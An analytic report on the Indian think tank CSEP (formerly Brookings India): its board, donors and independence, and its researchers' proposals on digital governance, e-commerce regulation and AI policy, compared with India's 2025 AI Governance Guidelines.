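# The Centre for Social and Economic Progress (formerly Brookings India) and AI policy in India

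## What is CSEP, and who runs and funds it?

The Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP) is a public policy think tank in New Delhi. It opened in 2013 as Brookings India, the Indian centre of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. It became independent in September 2020. In CSEP's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025), its chairman, Vikram Singh Mehta, put the number of employees at more than a hundred, some of them part-time or non-resident. Most of CSEP's research concerns economics, energy, health and foreign policy, and a small part concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

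CSEP is legally a company called CSEP Research Foundation, which it describes as a not-for-profit company limited by shares under Section 8 of India's Companies Act of 2013. A Section 8 company exists for a charitable purpose, which can include research and education. It may not pay dividends, so its shareholders can vote but have no claim on a surplus. CSEP's statutory filing for the year to March 2025, *Annual Return (other than OPCs and Small Companies)* (2026), lists 1,000 shares of Rs 100 each. Four companies hold 995 and one director, Gaurav Dalmia, holds the other five.

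CSEP's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) counts 56 publications and 46 blog posts for the year. Its research chapters cover foreign policy and security, climate change, minerals and mining, energy transition and clean mobility, growth and finance, and health and human development. Digital policy has no chapter of its own, but it has gradually appeared in the centre's lists of research areas. The web summary of CSEP's *Annual Report 2023* has no digital heading. In the 2024–25 report, the president, Laveesh Bhandari, put "digital ecosystem, technology and innovation" last among nine research sub-areas. The web summary of the 2025–2026 report includes "Digital Governance", and Bhandari wrote in the report that the centre would focus more on technology and the digital economy.

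CSEP's work on AI falls mostly under that heading. Brookings India held a seminar on AI in 2018, and CSEP's more recent digital work includes the 2025 report *Governing Digital India* and a 2026 report on e-commerce. In their latest annual messages, Mehta and Bhandari discuss AI mostly as software that their own researchers might use. Mehta said in 2026 that it supplements research and cannot replace original thought.

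### From Brookings India to CSEP

Mehta, a former chairman of the Shell companies in India, was the founding chairman of Brookings India and calls himself its first employee. In CSEP's 2024–25 report, he recalled sceptics telling him at the start that bureaucrats would not welcome unsolicited advice and that companies would not pay for research with no link to their business. He thinks both doubts were exaggerated.

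The separation took about two months. According to CSEP's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the Ministry of Corporate Affairs approved the name change on 30 July 2020, the two institutions formally separated on 10 September, and the new board first met, by video, on 24 September. The Brookings Institution's *Brookings India* page, now an archive, gives the date of the change as 11 September, a one-day difference that seems unimportant.

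Neither organisation gave a reason for the split when announcing it. CSEP wrote of a "fruitful partnership" and Brookings of an "impactful" one. The nearest thing to an explanation is a passage on fundraising in the 2020 report, where CSEP wrote that the transition let it become "a truly independent, Indian think tank". That describes a benefit of the split, but doesn't establish who wanted it or whether money, politics or a change of strategy in Washington lay behind it.

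CSEP is legally the same company as Brookings India under a new name, so the incorporation date on its filings is still 21 February 2013. CSEP says it inherited Brookings India's staff, values and funding structures, and it moved the older publications to its own website. At the end of March 2020, less than six months before the split, the company held about Rs 349 million in cash and bank balances, enough for roughly three years of spending at the rate of the time. But the board and senior management changed, and the centre could no longer rely on what its new president called the "overall umbrella" of Brookings.

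### The board and the presidents

The founding board of September 2020 had seven members. Five ran Indian business groups: Rahul Bajaj (Bajaj), Adi Godrej (Godrej), Hari Bhartia (Jubilant Bhartia), Gaurav Dalmia (Dalmia) and Vikram Kirloskar (Kirloskar Systems). The board elected Mehta, who came from the oil industry, as chairman. Rakesh Mohan was the only career economist. Bajaj seems to have mattered most among the businessmen, since Mehta wrote in CSEP's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) that the centre owed Bajaj its greatest debt of gratitude.

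CSEP, in *Centre for Social and Economic Progress appoints Rahul Bajaj, Vikram Singh Mehta* (2020), promised to widen the board to a mix of industrialists, academics and policy practitioners. The board has grown, but the mix has hardly changed. Mehta still chairs it. The other ten directors in the CSEP report for 2025–26 are:

- Mohan, Bhartia and Dalmia, from the founding board
- Pallavi Shroff, a corporate lawyer who joined in January 2021
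- Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw of the drug maker Biocon
- Niraj Bajaj of Bajaj Auto
- Naushad Forbes of the engineering firm Forbes Marshall
- Ajay Shriram of DCM Shriram
- Geetanjali Kirloskar of Kirloskar Systems
- Sanjay Nayar of Sorin Investments

Godrej left in April 2025. Mohan is still the only career economist.

Mohan was CSEP's first president, from October 2020 to May 2023, according to his biography on CSEP's seminar page *A Sixth of Humanity* (2025). He earned a doctorate in economics from Princeton in 1977 and was on the team that shaped India's economic reforms from the late 1980s onward. He was later chief economic adviser at the finance ministry, secretary of economic affairs, deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India (the central bank) and an executive director of the International Monetary Fund. Before becoming CSEP's president, he taught at Yale and was a distinguished fellow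 at Brookings India. He is now president emeritus and a distinguished fellow, and still does research, most recently on bad loans in Indian banks and on climate finance.

Bhandari succeeded him. In the 2024–25 report he wrote that he had taken over "almost two years ago", which fits a handover in the middle of 2023. He too is an economist, with a doctorate from Boston University, but he made his career in business. He built and sold three companies in research, analytics and digital services, including the economic research firm Indicus Analytics, and joined CSEP as a senior fellow in 2020. He says he inherited a growing organisation and only had to iron out "a crease or two".

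The chairman is also a full-time executive. CSEP's return for 2024–25 lists salaries of Rs 12.9 million for Mehta, Rs 9.8 million for Bhandari and Rs 3.6 million for Mohan, together about 12% of the year's turnover. The board met four times that year, with nine of its twelve directors at two meetings and six at the other two.

### Where the money comes from

CSEP relies on gifts and grants, and Mehta has written that it has no revenue model. Its oldest donors form the Founders Circle, 25 individuals, families and companies whose money built Brookings India. They include the Tata and Aditya Birla groups, Nita and Mukesh Ambani, Ajay Piramal, Standard Chartered, and Sudha and Kris Gopalakrishnan. The 2020 report and the latest one list the same 25. Larger donors who came later are called "patrons". The American retailer Walmart became the first in January 2021, and the engineering company Larsen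 & Toubro is the only other. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation and the Indian arms of Mitsubishi and Osaka Gas are called "friends".

CSEP also had 14 project donors in 2025–26, including the Gates Foundation, Citibank, the British foreign office, the German development agency GIZ, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Wipro Foundation. CSEP's annual report names the donors without amounts, but some of the funders publish their own figures. The Gates Foundation's *CSEP Research Foundation* (2021) page records a commitment of $1,706,709 over four years for work on human capital. At the exchange rate of the time, that was more than the centre's total income in 2019–20. The MacArthur Foundation's *Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP)* page lists a grant of $825,000 over three years, also from 2021, for work on the electricity sector.

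The accounts in the 2020 report cover the last two full financial years before the split. The table shows them alongside the 2024–25 return, in millions of rupees.

| Year to March | Income | Spending | Net worth at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 352.5 |
| 2020 | 103.1 | 113.5 | 348.6 |
| 2025 | 218.4 (turnover) | not in the return | 375.7 |

"Turnover" in the last row may be narrower than the "total income" of the earlier accounts, which for 2019–20 included Rs 22 million of "other income", probably interest on reserves. The centre's revenue grew about 2.7 times in five years if turnover excludes such income, and a little more than doubled if it includes it. Either way, CSEP is much bigger than Brookings India was, with revenue of around $2.6 million a year. Its reserves have barely changed, even before adjusting for inflation, so they are smaller relative to its size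 than they were in 2020.

That may be why both leaders have expressed worries about money in print. Mehta gave three reasons in CSEP's 2024–25 report. Indian law obliges large companies to spend part of their profits on social causes, but it is unclear whether gifts to think tanks count. The government has tightened its rules on foreign donations. And the newer generation of very rich Indians has yet to be persuaded that think tanks are useful. Several foreign or foreign-backed donors on the 2020 list, including the Ford, MacArthur and Oak foundations and Omidyar Network India, are missing from the latest one. The tighter rules on foreign donations could explain their absence, but their grants may simply have ended.

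### Independence, on paper and in practice

CSEP says on its website that its researchers "set the research agenda" and that the centre "does not hold an institutional view on any subject". It treats what scholars publish or say there as their own opinion. A proposal in a CSEP paper is therefore its author's own, and two CSEP scholars can contradict each other.

The claim about the agenda is less clear-cut than the one about views, because the president also sets directions. In 2026 Bhandari announced more work on technology and on Indian state governments, and according to the donors' page of the 2024–25 report, the president's research agenda guided the fundraising. Grants also come with set subjects, as the Gates and MacArthur ones did. CSEP scholars probably choose their questions freely within areas that someone has agreed to fund. This is normal for a think tank and leaves the conclusions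 open, but CSEP may leave some subjects unstudied partly because nobody funded them.

CSEP says it refuses gifts from donors who would impinge on its scholars' independence or try to fix their recommendations in advance. It also says it does no proprietary research, meaning research that stays private. Bhandari added in the CSEP report for 2025–26 that the centre takes no consulting assignments and that all its research goes through several layers of peer review before release. CSEP's disclosure page, *Annual Report Financials*, links to annual reports going back to 2013–14. A 2025 copy of that page on CSEP's test site also has quarterly receipts for foreign donations, but only up to March 2022.

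Most of the centre's directors are its funders or have ties to them. Eight of the eleven belong to the Founders Circle, either themselves or through their family or firm, and a ninth, Forbes, was a project donor in 2024–25. Only Mehta and Mohan have no such tie. The 2024–25 return lists no independent directors in the company-law sense, although a private company does not need any.

Some donors have a direct stake in digital policy. Walmart controls Flipkart, one of India's largest online retailers, and CSEP has published on e-commerce. Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group owns Jio, the country's biggest mobile operator, and CSEP's researchers write about telecoms regulation. These ties are not evidence that a donor has influenced a finding. But the safeguards are CSEP's promises about its own conduct, and outsiders can't check them because the donor lists don't show how much each donor gave or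 for which study.

Closeness to government seems to me at least as relevant as the corporate money.

Mohan has been on the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council since October 2021, so for the last year and a half of his presidency he was advising the government whose policies CSEP's scholars were assessing. Bhandari wrote in the 2024–25 report that all of CSEP's work was in line with two of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's goals, a developed India by 2047 and net zero emissions by 2070. Those goals are broad enough that a scholar can share them and still criticise a particular policy. The centre also needs official registration to receive money from abroad.

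CSEP could hardly achieve its aims while keeping its distance from officials. Mehta wrote in CSEP's report for 2020 that a think tank has no formal standing in Indian policymaking, and that its influence depends entirely on how the authorities respond to its work. The two official bodies that matter most on AI are the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is the lead ministry for AI and data protection, and NITI Aayog, the government's own policy think tank, which wrote India's national AI strategy in 2018.

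## How do CSEP's researchers think India should govern its digital economy?

Two CSEP reports deal with this question most directly. In *Governing Digital India* (2025), Deepak Maheshwari and Bhavna Sharma argue that too many ministries and agencies govern the same digital services, and that India should consider merging three of the ministries into one. The *India E-Commerce Report 2026* argues that the government should punish proven abuses by the big platforms instead of capping their size.

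Maheshwari, who led the first report, is an engineer with a law degree. He worked on public policy for Microsoft, Mastercard and Symantec before he became a senior policy adviser at CSEP. Sharma was a research associate there.

### Carriage, content and conduct

Three central ministries do most of the governing. The Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications, oversees telephone and internet networks. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting oversees what appears on television and streaming services. MeitY handles information technology. This division made sense when telephones, televisions and computers were separate machines. Now people watch television on their phones, and one company can sell internet access, programmes and cloud computing. Maheshwari and Sharma call this "convergence", and they propose to sort digital activity by function with what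 they call the 3Cs framework:

- Carriage is the infrastructure over which information travels, such as copper wire, optical fibre, mobile networks and satellites.
- Content is the information itself: voice, video and data, and perhaps one day touch, smell and taste.
- Conduct is how everyone involved behaves. It covers competition, data protection, cybersecurity, sustainability, quality of service and AI.

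Responsibility for conduct is the most scattered. The table shows which bodies govern four parts of it, according to the report's summary.

| Area | Bodies involved |
|---|---|
| Competition | Ministry of Corporate Affairs, Competition Commission of India, Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) |
| Data protection | Mainly MeitY |
| Cybersecurity | National Security Council Secretariat, DoT, MeitY, Ministry of Home Affairs |
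| Sustainability | Environment ministry, MeitY |

MeitY shares oversight of AI with at least four other bodies. India's constitution gives the central government authority over telecoms and broadcasting, but every state also has its own information technology department and policy.

The summary's discussion of data protection is mainly about who is in charge, and it barely covers what the rules on consent or data sharing should be. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, so personal data at least has a law and a lead ministry. Maheshwari counts non-personal data (information that isn't about identifiable people) among the subjects that nobody is clearly in charge of.

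### What the overlaps are, and what they cost

The clearest example is IPTV, television delivered over a broadband connection. Tech Observer's *India needs unified digital governance to fix fragmented regulatory structure* quotes the authors as saying that a company offering it needs both a Department of Telecommunications licence under the Telegraph Act of 1885 and a registration with the broadcasting ministry under a cable television law of 1995. Both permits date from a time when a service was clearly either telecoms or broadcasting.

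Maheshwari gives more examples in his seminar slides, also titled *Governing Digital India* (2025). He thinks it is unclear who is responsible for internet blocking, who sets policy on encryption, and whether people who post videos online count as broadcasters. His examples of regulatory overreach include price rules for television channels and internet shutdowns. He also describes the tribunal for telecom disputes as overburdened, and Digital Bharat Nidhi, a public fund for extending telecom services, as underused.

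The tribunal's workload and the idle fund are problems of capacity rather than overlap, and a merger would not obviously solve them. Internet shutdowns are a question of how much power the state should have, and a single ministry could order them as easily as several could.

The authors say that overlaps waste public money, lead to long litigation between agencies and make companies reluctant to invest. A CSEP blog post on the report, *Governance Framework of Digital India*, adds delayed innovation and greater cybersecurity risk. These harms are plausible, but the summary, the slides and the blog post give no figures for them. The IPTV case shows that a company needs two permits, but not how long the second one takes, what it costs, or how many companies gave up. A count of court cases between agencies, or of the months between application and launch, would have made the argument much stronger.

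The international rankings in the slides are the nearest thing to measurement, and they don't support the case much. India came 49th of 133 countries in a 2024 index of network readiness and 97th of 193 in an index of electronic government. Singapore, where one authority oversees telecoms, broadcasting and information technology, came second and third respectively. But the United States came first for network readiness with a decentralised system. India's best result was in cybersecurity, where four Indian bodies share responsibility. It scored 98.5, ahead of Estonia (95) and China (91.6).

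### How other countries do it

Maheshwari and Sharma describe four broad approaches. The United States has historically left the market alone and helped its companies grow into global leaders through a liberal policy on technology exports. The European Union puts individual rights first and writes prescriptive rules, which Maheshwari and Sharma say "allegedly" burden foreign companies. China combines strong innovation with laws that they say "allegedly" let the state control and monitor its citizens.

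The researchers see India taking a fourth approach, sometimes called "techno-nationalism", although no official document sets it out. The Indian state builds digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payments) and promotes the model abroad. The researchers describe India's treatment of foreign companies as "regulated flexibility and controlled freedom".

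These descriptions of regulatory philosophy give little guidance on how many ministries a country needs. Singapore and the United Kingdom, which the report also covers, are more relevant. Each has one main communications regulator but leaves cybersecurity to a separate agency. Some details in the slides are unreliable. For example, Maheshwari lists Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 and Cybersecurity Act of 2018 as British laws.

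### The three options

The most cautious option is to keep the present ministries and improve how they share information and coordinate. This preserves expertise, but Maheshwari expects stagnation and conflicting signals to continue.

A bolder option would replace the three ministries with two, one for carriage and one for content. The ministries would make policy, and an independent regulator would issue licences, as in India's financial sector. Telecoms and broadcasting networks would then come under the same rules, but the two ministries might fail to cooperate.

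The boldest of the three options is "one ministry, one law, one regulator, one tribunal", with a new Ministry of Digital Ecosystem taking over telecoms, broadcasting and information technology. The researchers seem to prefer this option. Although the summary presents all three as options, they call the single ministry their "rather bold proposal" in a question-and-answer section. They would also accept two ministries.

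An invented company shows the difference. Suppose it sells broadband, a streaming service and cloud storage.

If India kept its present ministries but coordinated them better, a company with telecom, broadcasting and cloud businesses would still go to the Department of Telecommunications about its network, the broadcasting ministry about its programmes and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology about its cloud business. But if hackers broke in and two ministries gave it different instructions, it could ask a coordinating body to settle the matter.

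With two ministries, the broadband would fall under carriage and the streaming under content. The cloud business is harder to place. The report's summary lists data centres as physical infrastructure, which suggests carriage, but Maheshwari, who wrote the framework, grouped data centres and cloud computing with content in *Review, Reshuffle, Restructure*, a January 2026 article in Dataquest. With the classification this unclear, two rival ministries would surely disagree over it.

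With a single ministry, the company would have one policymaker, one licensing regulator and one tribunal for all three businesses. But if a competitor accused the company of unfairly bundling streaming with broadband, the case would still go to the Competition Commission. A serious security breach could still involve the home ministry.

That last point is a weakness in the whole scheme. The reorganisation deals with only two of the framework's three parts. According to Tech Observer, the paper proposes keeping separate oversight of competition, data protection and cybersecurity, with the Competition Commission and a planned Digital Markets Unit handling conduct alongside the sector regulators. That is reasonable, because a ministry that promotes an industry is badly placed to police it. But the paper's list of overlapping bodies is longest for conduct, and merging DoT and MeitY would reduce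 the four cybersecurity bodies to three at best.

The single tribunal would also change less than the slogan suggests. Maheshwari's slides show that the telecom disputes tribunal already serves all three sectors and that TRAI already regulates both telecoms and broadcasting. The main changes would be the single ministry and the single law.

### Why it hasn't happened

The idea goes back to at least 1968, when a government commission on administrative reform noted the links between the communications and broadcasting ministries. The telecom policy of 1999 recognised convergence, and in 2001 the government introduced a Convergence Communications Bill, which lapsed in 2004. Maheshwari and Sharma blame "systemic stasis", or resistance to change. They want India to revive the bill as the first step of a four-part plan they call RACE: recognise convergence in law, adopt it by reorganising the ministries,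 catalyse it with simpler licensing that treats all technologies alike, and encourage it by reducing the burden on start-ups.

The researchers acknowledge that politicians and officials would probably resist, especially if ministries had to hand their licensing powers to an independent regulator. They also acknowledge that a single ministry could hold too much power. This seems the most serious of their concerns, because the same minister would be responsible for the networks and for what people may see on them. The researchers propose annual audits of the regulators and oversight by parliamentary committees, but these would help only if the regulator were truly independent.

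The states are another problem, since a merger in New Delhi would leave each state's own department in place. The authors propose that NITI Aayog run coordination with the states, and that village and city councils be involved in practical matters such as where cables can go. Finally, the government would have to move licences issued under the old laws to the new regime in a way that courts and companies accept. The authors think political will and open consultation can overcome these problems. They may be right, but the 2001 bill failed for lack of them, and the ministries with the most to lose would have to help write the new one.

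Some official bodies have moved in the same direction. In January 2023, TRAI asked for comments on bringing the carriage of broadcasting and telecoms together in *Regulating Converged Digital Technologies and Services*. TelecomTalk reported in *TRAI Backs Proposal to Merge DoT, I&B, and IT Ministries* that a senior TRAI official favoured a merger and that a parliamentary committee had recommended a unified ministry.

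Former officials were less keen when Maheshwari presented the report on 30 October 2025. CSEP's seminar page *Governing Digital India* (2025) names three panellists:

- Shyamal Ghosh, a former telecom secretary, who was in office when the government introduced the 2001 bill
- V. Sridhar, a professor at the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore
- Shweta Rajpal Kohli, head of the Startup Policy Forum

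Laveesh Bhandari chaired the seminar. According to ThePrint, a former telecom secretary, presumably Ghosh, said there that "no governance is best governance". A former MeitY secretary, who apparently spoke from the audience, thought the issues were too complex for one ministry to handle.

Someone who wants less regulation could still support a merger if it removed permits. The former MeitY secretary's doubt challenges the plan's central idea, because departments within a very large ministry can have the same turf wars, where outsiders can't see them. But former officials may be fond of the ministries they ran.

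### Online shopping

*Governing Digital India* recommends leaving competition issues to the Competition Commission. The e-commerce report covers a market where the commission has spent years investigating the two leading firms, Amazon and Flipkart.

The report compares market estimates, web traffic and company margins in India, China, Brazil and Mexico. It counts only goods, not travel, tickets or digital subscriptions. By its estimates, Indian e-commerce grew from $14 billion in 2014 to $120–130 billion in 2024. Amazon and Flipkart, including Flipkart's affiliates, hold 55–65% of the market and get about 87% of monthly web visits.

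The consultancy Bain, working with Flipkart, put online retail at $65–66 billion in 2025, as Rediff's *India's e-retail aisles buzz again, market hits $66 billion* (2026) reported. That is about half of CSEP's figure for the year before. CSEP's total may include sales between businesses, which would explain part of the gap. But if Amazon and Flipkart held 55–65% of that total, they would sell at least $66 billion, as much as Bain's entire market, so their share probably refers to a narrower market. CSEP's researchers call measurement the most critical gap in the policy debate and ask for consistent definitions and better public data.

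They don't think the concentration is alarming. Taobao and Tmall get 97% of the listed web traffic in China, and the top two sites get 78% in Brazil and 67% in Mexico. Large platforms have lower costs per delivery and attract more buyers and sellers, so the authors expect a few firms to dominate anywhere. They also say new firms keep entering the market in niches. The growth of quick commerce, which delivers within minutes and made up 16–17% of online retail in Bain's 2025 figures, partly supports this. Web visits are a weak measure of concentration, though, because they miss people who shop through apps.

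The authors think the bigger problem is that the sector is mostly unprofitable. Indian platforms have gross margins of 40–43%, about the same as Alibaba's in China, but Alibaba also has a net margin of about 9%. Average revenue per user is about $107 a year in India, against $350 in Brazil, $514 in Mexico and $1,330 in China. Income per person in China is roughly five times India's, so lower incomes can't explain all of the twelvefold gap in revenue per user. Costs are high too. Indian customers return 25–40% of orders, compared with 17–25% globally, and pay cash on delivery for almost half.

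The authors conclude that caps on size, limits on platform ownership and blanket restrictions on foreign investment would harm a sector that is already struggling. They want the authorities to investigate specific behaviour, such as predatory pricing, exclusive deals with sellers and platforms favouring their own products, and penalise it "where proven". They also want more attention to the pay, safety and social security of delivery workers.

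The summary names neither authors nor a funder. This matters more than usual because Flipkart's parent, Walmart, is a CSEP patron. Flipkart would welcome the argument against size caps. But India's investment rules let foreign companies own a marketplace that connects buyers with sellers, not a shop that sells its own stock, and the authors write that platforms have evaded these rules by indirectly controlling stock and prices. Flipkart is unlikely to have wanted that claim published.

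### Has India proved any abuses?

The Competition Commission ordered an investigation of Amazon and Flipkart in 2020. Its investigators found that both had broken competition law by favouring selected sellers, according to Reuters' *India probe finds Amazon, Walmart's Flipkart breached antitrust laws* (2024). The investigators' reports are not public, but Reuters saw them. According to its summary, published by Malay Mail (2024), Amazon had six preferred sellers and Flipkart had 33, and these sellers got warehousing, marketing and other services at very low cost. The investigators also objected to exclusive phone launches and to selling far below cost to drive out competitors, according to The News International's *India's antitrust findings reveal Amazon, Flipkart's missteps*. These findings are not a final ruling.

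CSEP's e-commerce report attributes companies' losses to customers' low incomes, long distances and returned goods. A company that sells below cost to drive out rivals would also lose money. Both explanations could be partly true, and low margins alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

The Confederation of All India Traders, which represents small traders, said on its website that the findings vindicated them and demanded immediate action. Mookerji (2026) reported in *Why foreign-owned ecom firms' operating models are under the lens* that consumer goods distributors have asked the government whether foreign-owned platforms may now run stock-holding businesses through warehouses and "dark stores".

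A regulator that punishes only proven abuses can take years to act, and a small seller could easily go out of business in that time. In April 2026, six years after the investigation began, the Karnataka High Court was still considering whether investigators could add more parties to the case, Singhania (2026) reported in *Karnataka High Court Reserves Orders On Pleas Challenging CCI Probe*. Courts can also overturn penalties. In a separate merger case, the Supreme Court in May 2026 set aside a Rs 2.02 billion penalty that the commission had imposed on Amazon in 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court of India set aside Competition Commission of India order*.

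In August 2025, Parliament's finance committee reached the opposite conclusion to CSEP's researchers and called for rules that apply before harm occurs (PRS Legislative Research, *Standing Committee Report Summary*). Another committee wanted to ban selective discounts and make platforms publish how they rank products, according to a separate PRS Legislative Research summary. The government had drafted a Digital Competition Bill covering nine practices, but withdrew it. In research partly funded by Google and Amazon, Konark Bhandari (2025) of the think tank Carnegie India argued that many of the nine practices can also help competition, so regulators should judge them case by case.

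CSEP's researchers have a good case against size caps, which would punish a company for growing even if it had done nothing wrong. But India could set rules in advance without limiting size. For instance, it could require every large platform to publish its ranking criteria, and investigate disputed practices such as discounts case by case. Laveesh Bhandari had a chance to discuss such choices with the economist Deepak Mishra at *India's Digital Future*, a CSEP seminar on 5 August 2026. Anita Gurumurthy, whose organisation, IT for Change, works on platform regulation, moderated the seminar. CSEP asked them, among other things, how to balance innovation, competition and inclusion.

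## What have CSEP's researchers said about AI rules and computing power in India?

CSEP's researchers have said little about either subject. The centre appears to have published no dedicated study of AI regulation, AI's effect on jobs, or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models). Most of what its researchers have said on these subjects is in a few passages of *Governing Digital India* and in articles Maheshwari wrote afterwards. Constantino Xavier, a foreign policy scholar at the centre, approaches AI through technology diplomacy. The fullest discussion of AI itself is probably a blog post that predates CSEP. It covers a seminar Brookings India held in 2018, and its main ideas came from a visiting professor.

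### The 2018 seminar

On 5 July 2018, visiting speaker Vasant Dhar of New York University's Stern School of Business gave a talk in New Delhi about when people should let machines decide for them. Dhar had also founded a hedge fund based on machine learning. He took his examples from investing, sport, driverless cars and social media, according to Brookings India's *When should we trust Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Maneka Gandhi, then the minister for women and child development, attended.

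CSEP's blog post *The ascent of Artificial Intelligence* explains that Dhar judged each use of AI by how predictable the problem is and how serious an error would be, because machines that learn from examples make mistakes and can't explain them. A spam filter that is wrong about one message in a hundred occasionally loses an email, while a car that misjudged one junction in a hundred would probably crash within days. Dhar's own example was the driverless car. He considered its problem highly predictable but its errors serious.

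Over time, more data may make a problem more predictable, and a safety device may make errors less harmful. Dhar used the term "automation frontier" for the area where people are willing to trust the machine, and said AI professionals try to move most problems there.

This approach is sensible for a well-understood task, but it requires knowing the error rate and the harm from errors in advance, and for a new system both may be unknown. It also doesn't settle whose losses count. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose a house. Because the bank chooses the system, it may accept an error rate that the applicant would not.

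The CSEP post then turns to the nation-state and describes four national approaches to data:

- The United States treats data as an asset to make money from, and its internet giants have started to resemble states themselves.
- The European Union and Japan treat data as a risk and try to prevent misuse, though enforcement is hard.
- China links data together for surveillance and state control.
- India uses data for inclusion, with people choosing what to share and the state using AI to improve public services.

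Seven years later, Maheshwari and Sharma's comparison of digital governance around the world takes much the same approach. The description of India was generous for 2018, when the country still had no data protection law to make consent meaningful.

Anna Roy, an adviser at NITI Aayog, responded to Dhar and named five sectors that could benefit greatly from AI: agriculture, health, education, urbanisation and mobility. She recommended more research, more training, faster adoption, and attention to ethics and security.

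Dhar's question about the consequences of errors is more relevant today than the post's account of how AI is made. The post calls algorithms free and data expensive, but it doesn't mention chips or electricity, which are both now central to India's AI policy.

### AI in *Governing Digital India*

Maheshwari and Sharma put AI under "conduct" in their 3Cs framework. In CSEP's summary of their report, MeitY leads on AI and shares oversight with NITI Aayog, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council and the consumer affairs ministry. CSEP's blog post on the report leaves out the last two and adds the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser.

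Two of the bodies on these lists, NITI Aayog and the Economic Advisory Council, give advice and cannot fine anyone, so their involvement doesn't by itself expose a company to conflicting orders. The lists would be more useful if they separated the bodies that can issue binding rules from those that write strategies.

The sources also differ on AI's place in the framework. The summary includes it among the forms of conduct, but the blog post and the diagram in Maheshwari's seminar slides do not. The CSEP slides list it with paging, internet blocking and non-personal data as a subject whose ownership and accountability are ambiguous. This seems to conflict with the summary's statement that MeitY is mainly in charge. They could both be true if MeitY leads on policy but nobody knows who would be accountable for a particular harm, although the researchers don't say this explicitly.

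They focus much more on who governs AI than on what the rules should be. In the summary and slides, they take no position on whether India needs an AI law, who should pay when an AI system causes harm, or whether developers should have to test their models before release.

The single ministry they seem to prefer would also do little for AI. It would replace MeitY on their lists of bodies that oversee AI, but every other body would remain, because neither the telecom ministry nor the broadcasting ministry is on those lists. With two ministries, it is unclear which would be responsible for AI, since AI is neither carriage nor content.

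### Does fragmented regulation delay AI?

The blog post lists "delayed innovation in AI" among the costs of India's overlapping institutions. The researchers give no figures for this or any of the other costs, and they do not name an AI product that launched late, a firm that moved abroad, or a developer that received conflicting instructions from two ministries.

Their best example of overlap, the two permits that internet television requires, doesn't easily apply to AI because they identify no equivalent pair for an AI developer. Unclear responsibility could still discourage investment if companies fear that some regulator will intervene later. But it could also encourage it, because a company may move faster when no regulator is sure that a product falls under its authority.

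Maheshwari's slides include scores from a 2024 index of AI preparedness. India scored 0.5, against 0.6 for China and Malaysia, 0.7 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Estonia, and 0.8 for Singapore. The scores can't show that overlapping ministries caused India's gap, which shortages of money, skills or chips might explain just as well.

Nearly 90% of Indian start-ups use AI in some form, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau. This doesn't suggest that companies are holding back, but it doesn't refute a claim about innovation either, because it measures use and may count a start-up that adds a chatbot to its website. Interviews with developers about which approvals they sought and how long they waited would be a better test.

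In the magazine article *India's 3C reset*, Maheshwari (2025) also wrote that a third of humanity is still offline and that AI amplifies the digital divide. This is a different worry from delayed innovation, and a country could reduce one while making the other worse.

### How the government's guidelines compare

MeitY published the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025, the month after Maheshwari presented his report. The committee that drafted them concluded that India can deal with many AI risks under its existing laws, including those on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime.

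According to the PIB explainer, the committee also found it unclear how to divide liability among those who develop, deploy and use an AI system, how data protection principles apply to AI development, and what the law should say about training on copyrighted material. It proposed targeted amendments for such problems and left new laws on emerging risks to the long-term part of its plan. In the meantime, it wants companies to publish transparency reports and let people report harms, and it advises regulators to avoid compulsory licences and approvals unless necessary.

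Three bodies would support this approach:

- The AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across the government.
- The Technology & Policy Expert Committee would advise the group.
- The AI Safety Institute would do safety research, draft standards and testing methods, and give regulators technical guidance.

Existing regulators would keep their powers. If a bank's AI system misused customers' data and wrongly refused them loans, the Reserve Bank of India would still supervise the bank, and the Data Protection Board would still enforce the privacy law. The AI Governance Group would try to keep the two regulators consistent.

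Neither the Guidelines nor *Governing Digital India* compares itself with the other, so this comparison is an inference from the two texts. Both describe responsibility for AI as spread over many agencies. The Guidelines coordinate those agencies without merging any, which puts them much closer to Maheshwari and Sharma's first option (keep the ministries and improve coordination) than to their third (a single ministry). In describing the first option, the researchers call a coordinating mechanism essential. The main difference is that the Guidelines add new bodies, so more institutions will deal with AI.

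Maheshwari fears stagnation and conflicting signals. The AI Governance Group could avoid both if it can settle disputes between ministries, but the PIB explainer describes only a coordinating and guiding role and mentions no power to overrule anyone.

Even so, coordination looks like the better choice for AI. A lender, a hospital and a broadcaster may all use the same model, and the harm it can do depends mostly on how they use it. Merging the communications ministries wouldn't bring banking or medicine under the same authority. The Guidelines' weak point is enforcement and redress. PIB acknowledges that voluntary frameworks have no legal force and that people often lack an effective way to complain, and better coordination between agencies wouldn't fix either problem.

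Two months after the Guidelines came out, Maheshwari wrote in Dataquest that new generative AI tools and agentic tools, which can act on a user's behalf, have enormous potential and pose "grave challenges". He called for a committee to review India's digital laws and institutions in 2026 and recommend policies for the next two decades. He didn't discuss the Guidelines or say how the committee should deal with AI.

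### Who would regulate data centres?

The report's summary and Maheshwari's January 2026 article classify data centres differently. In the article, he contrasted investment in 5G networks, submarine cables and satellites, which he called carriage, with the even larger investment in data centres for storage, cloud computing and "AI processing in the form of 'content'".

This may not be a direct contradiction. The summary defines carriage as the infrastructure over which content travels, while a data centre mostly stores and processes information. The summary does list data centres as physical infrastructure, but the same list includes television sets and cameras, which would not normally be called carriage. Maheshwari may also have been writing loosely in a short article. The classification would still matter a great deal if India created separate ministries for carriage and content.

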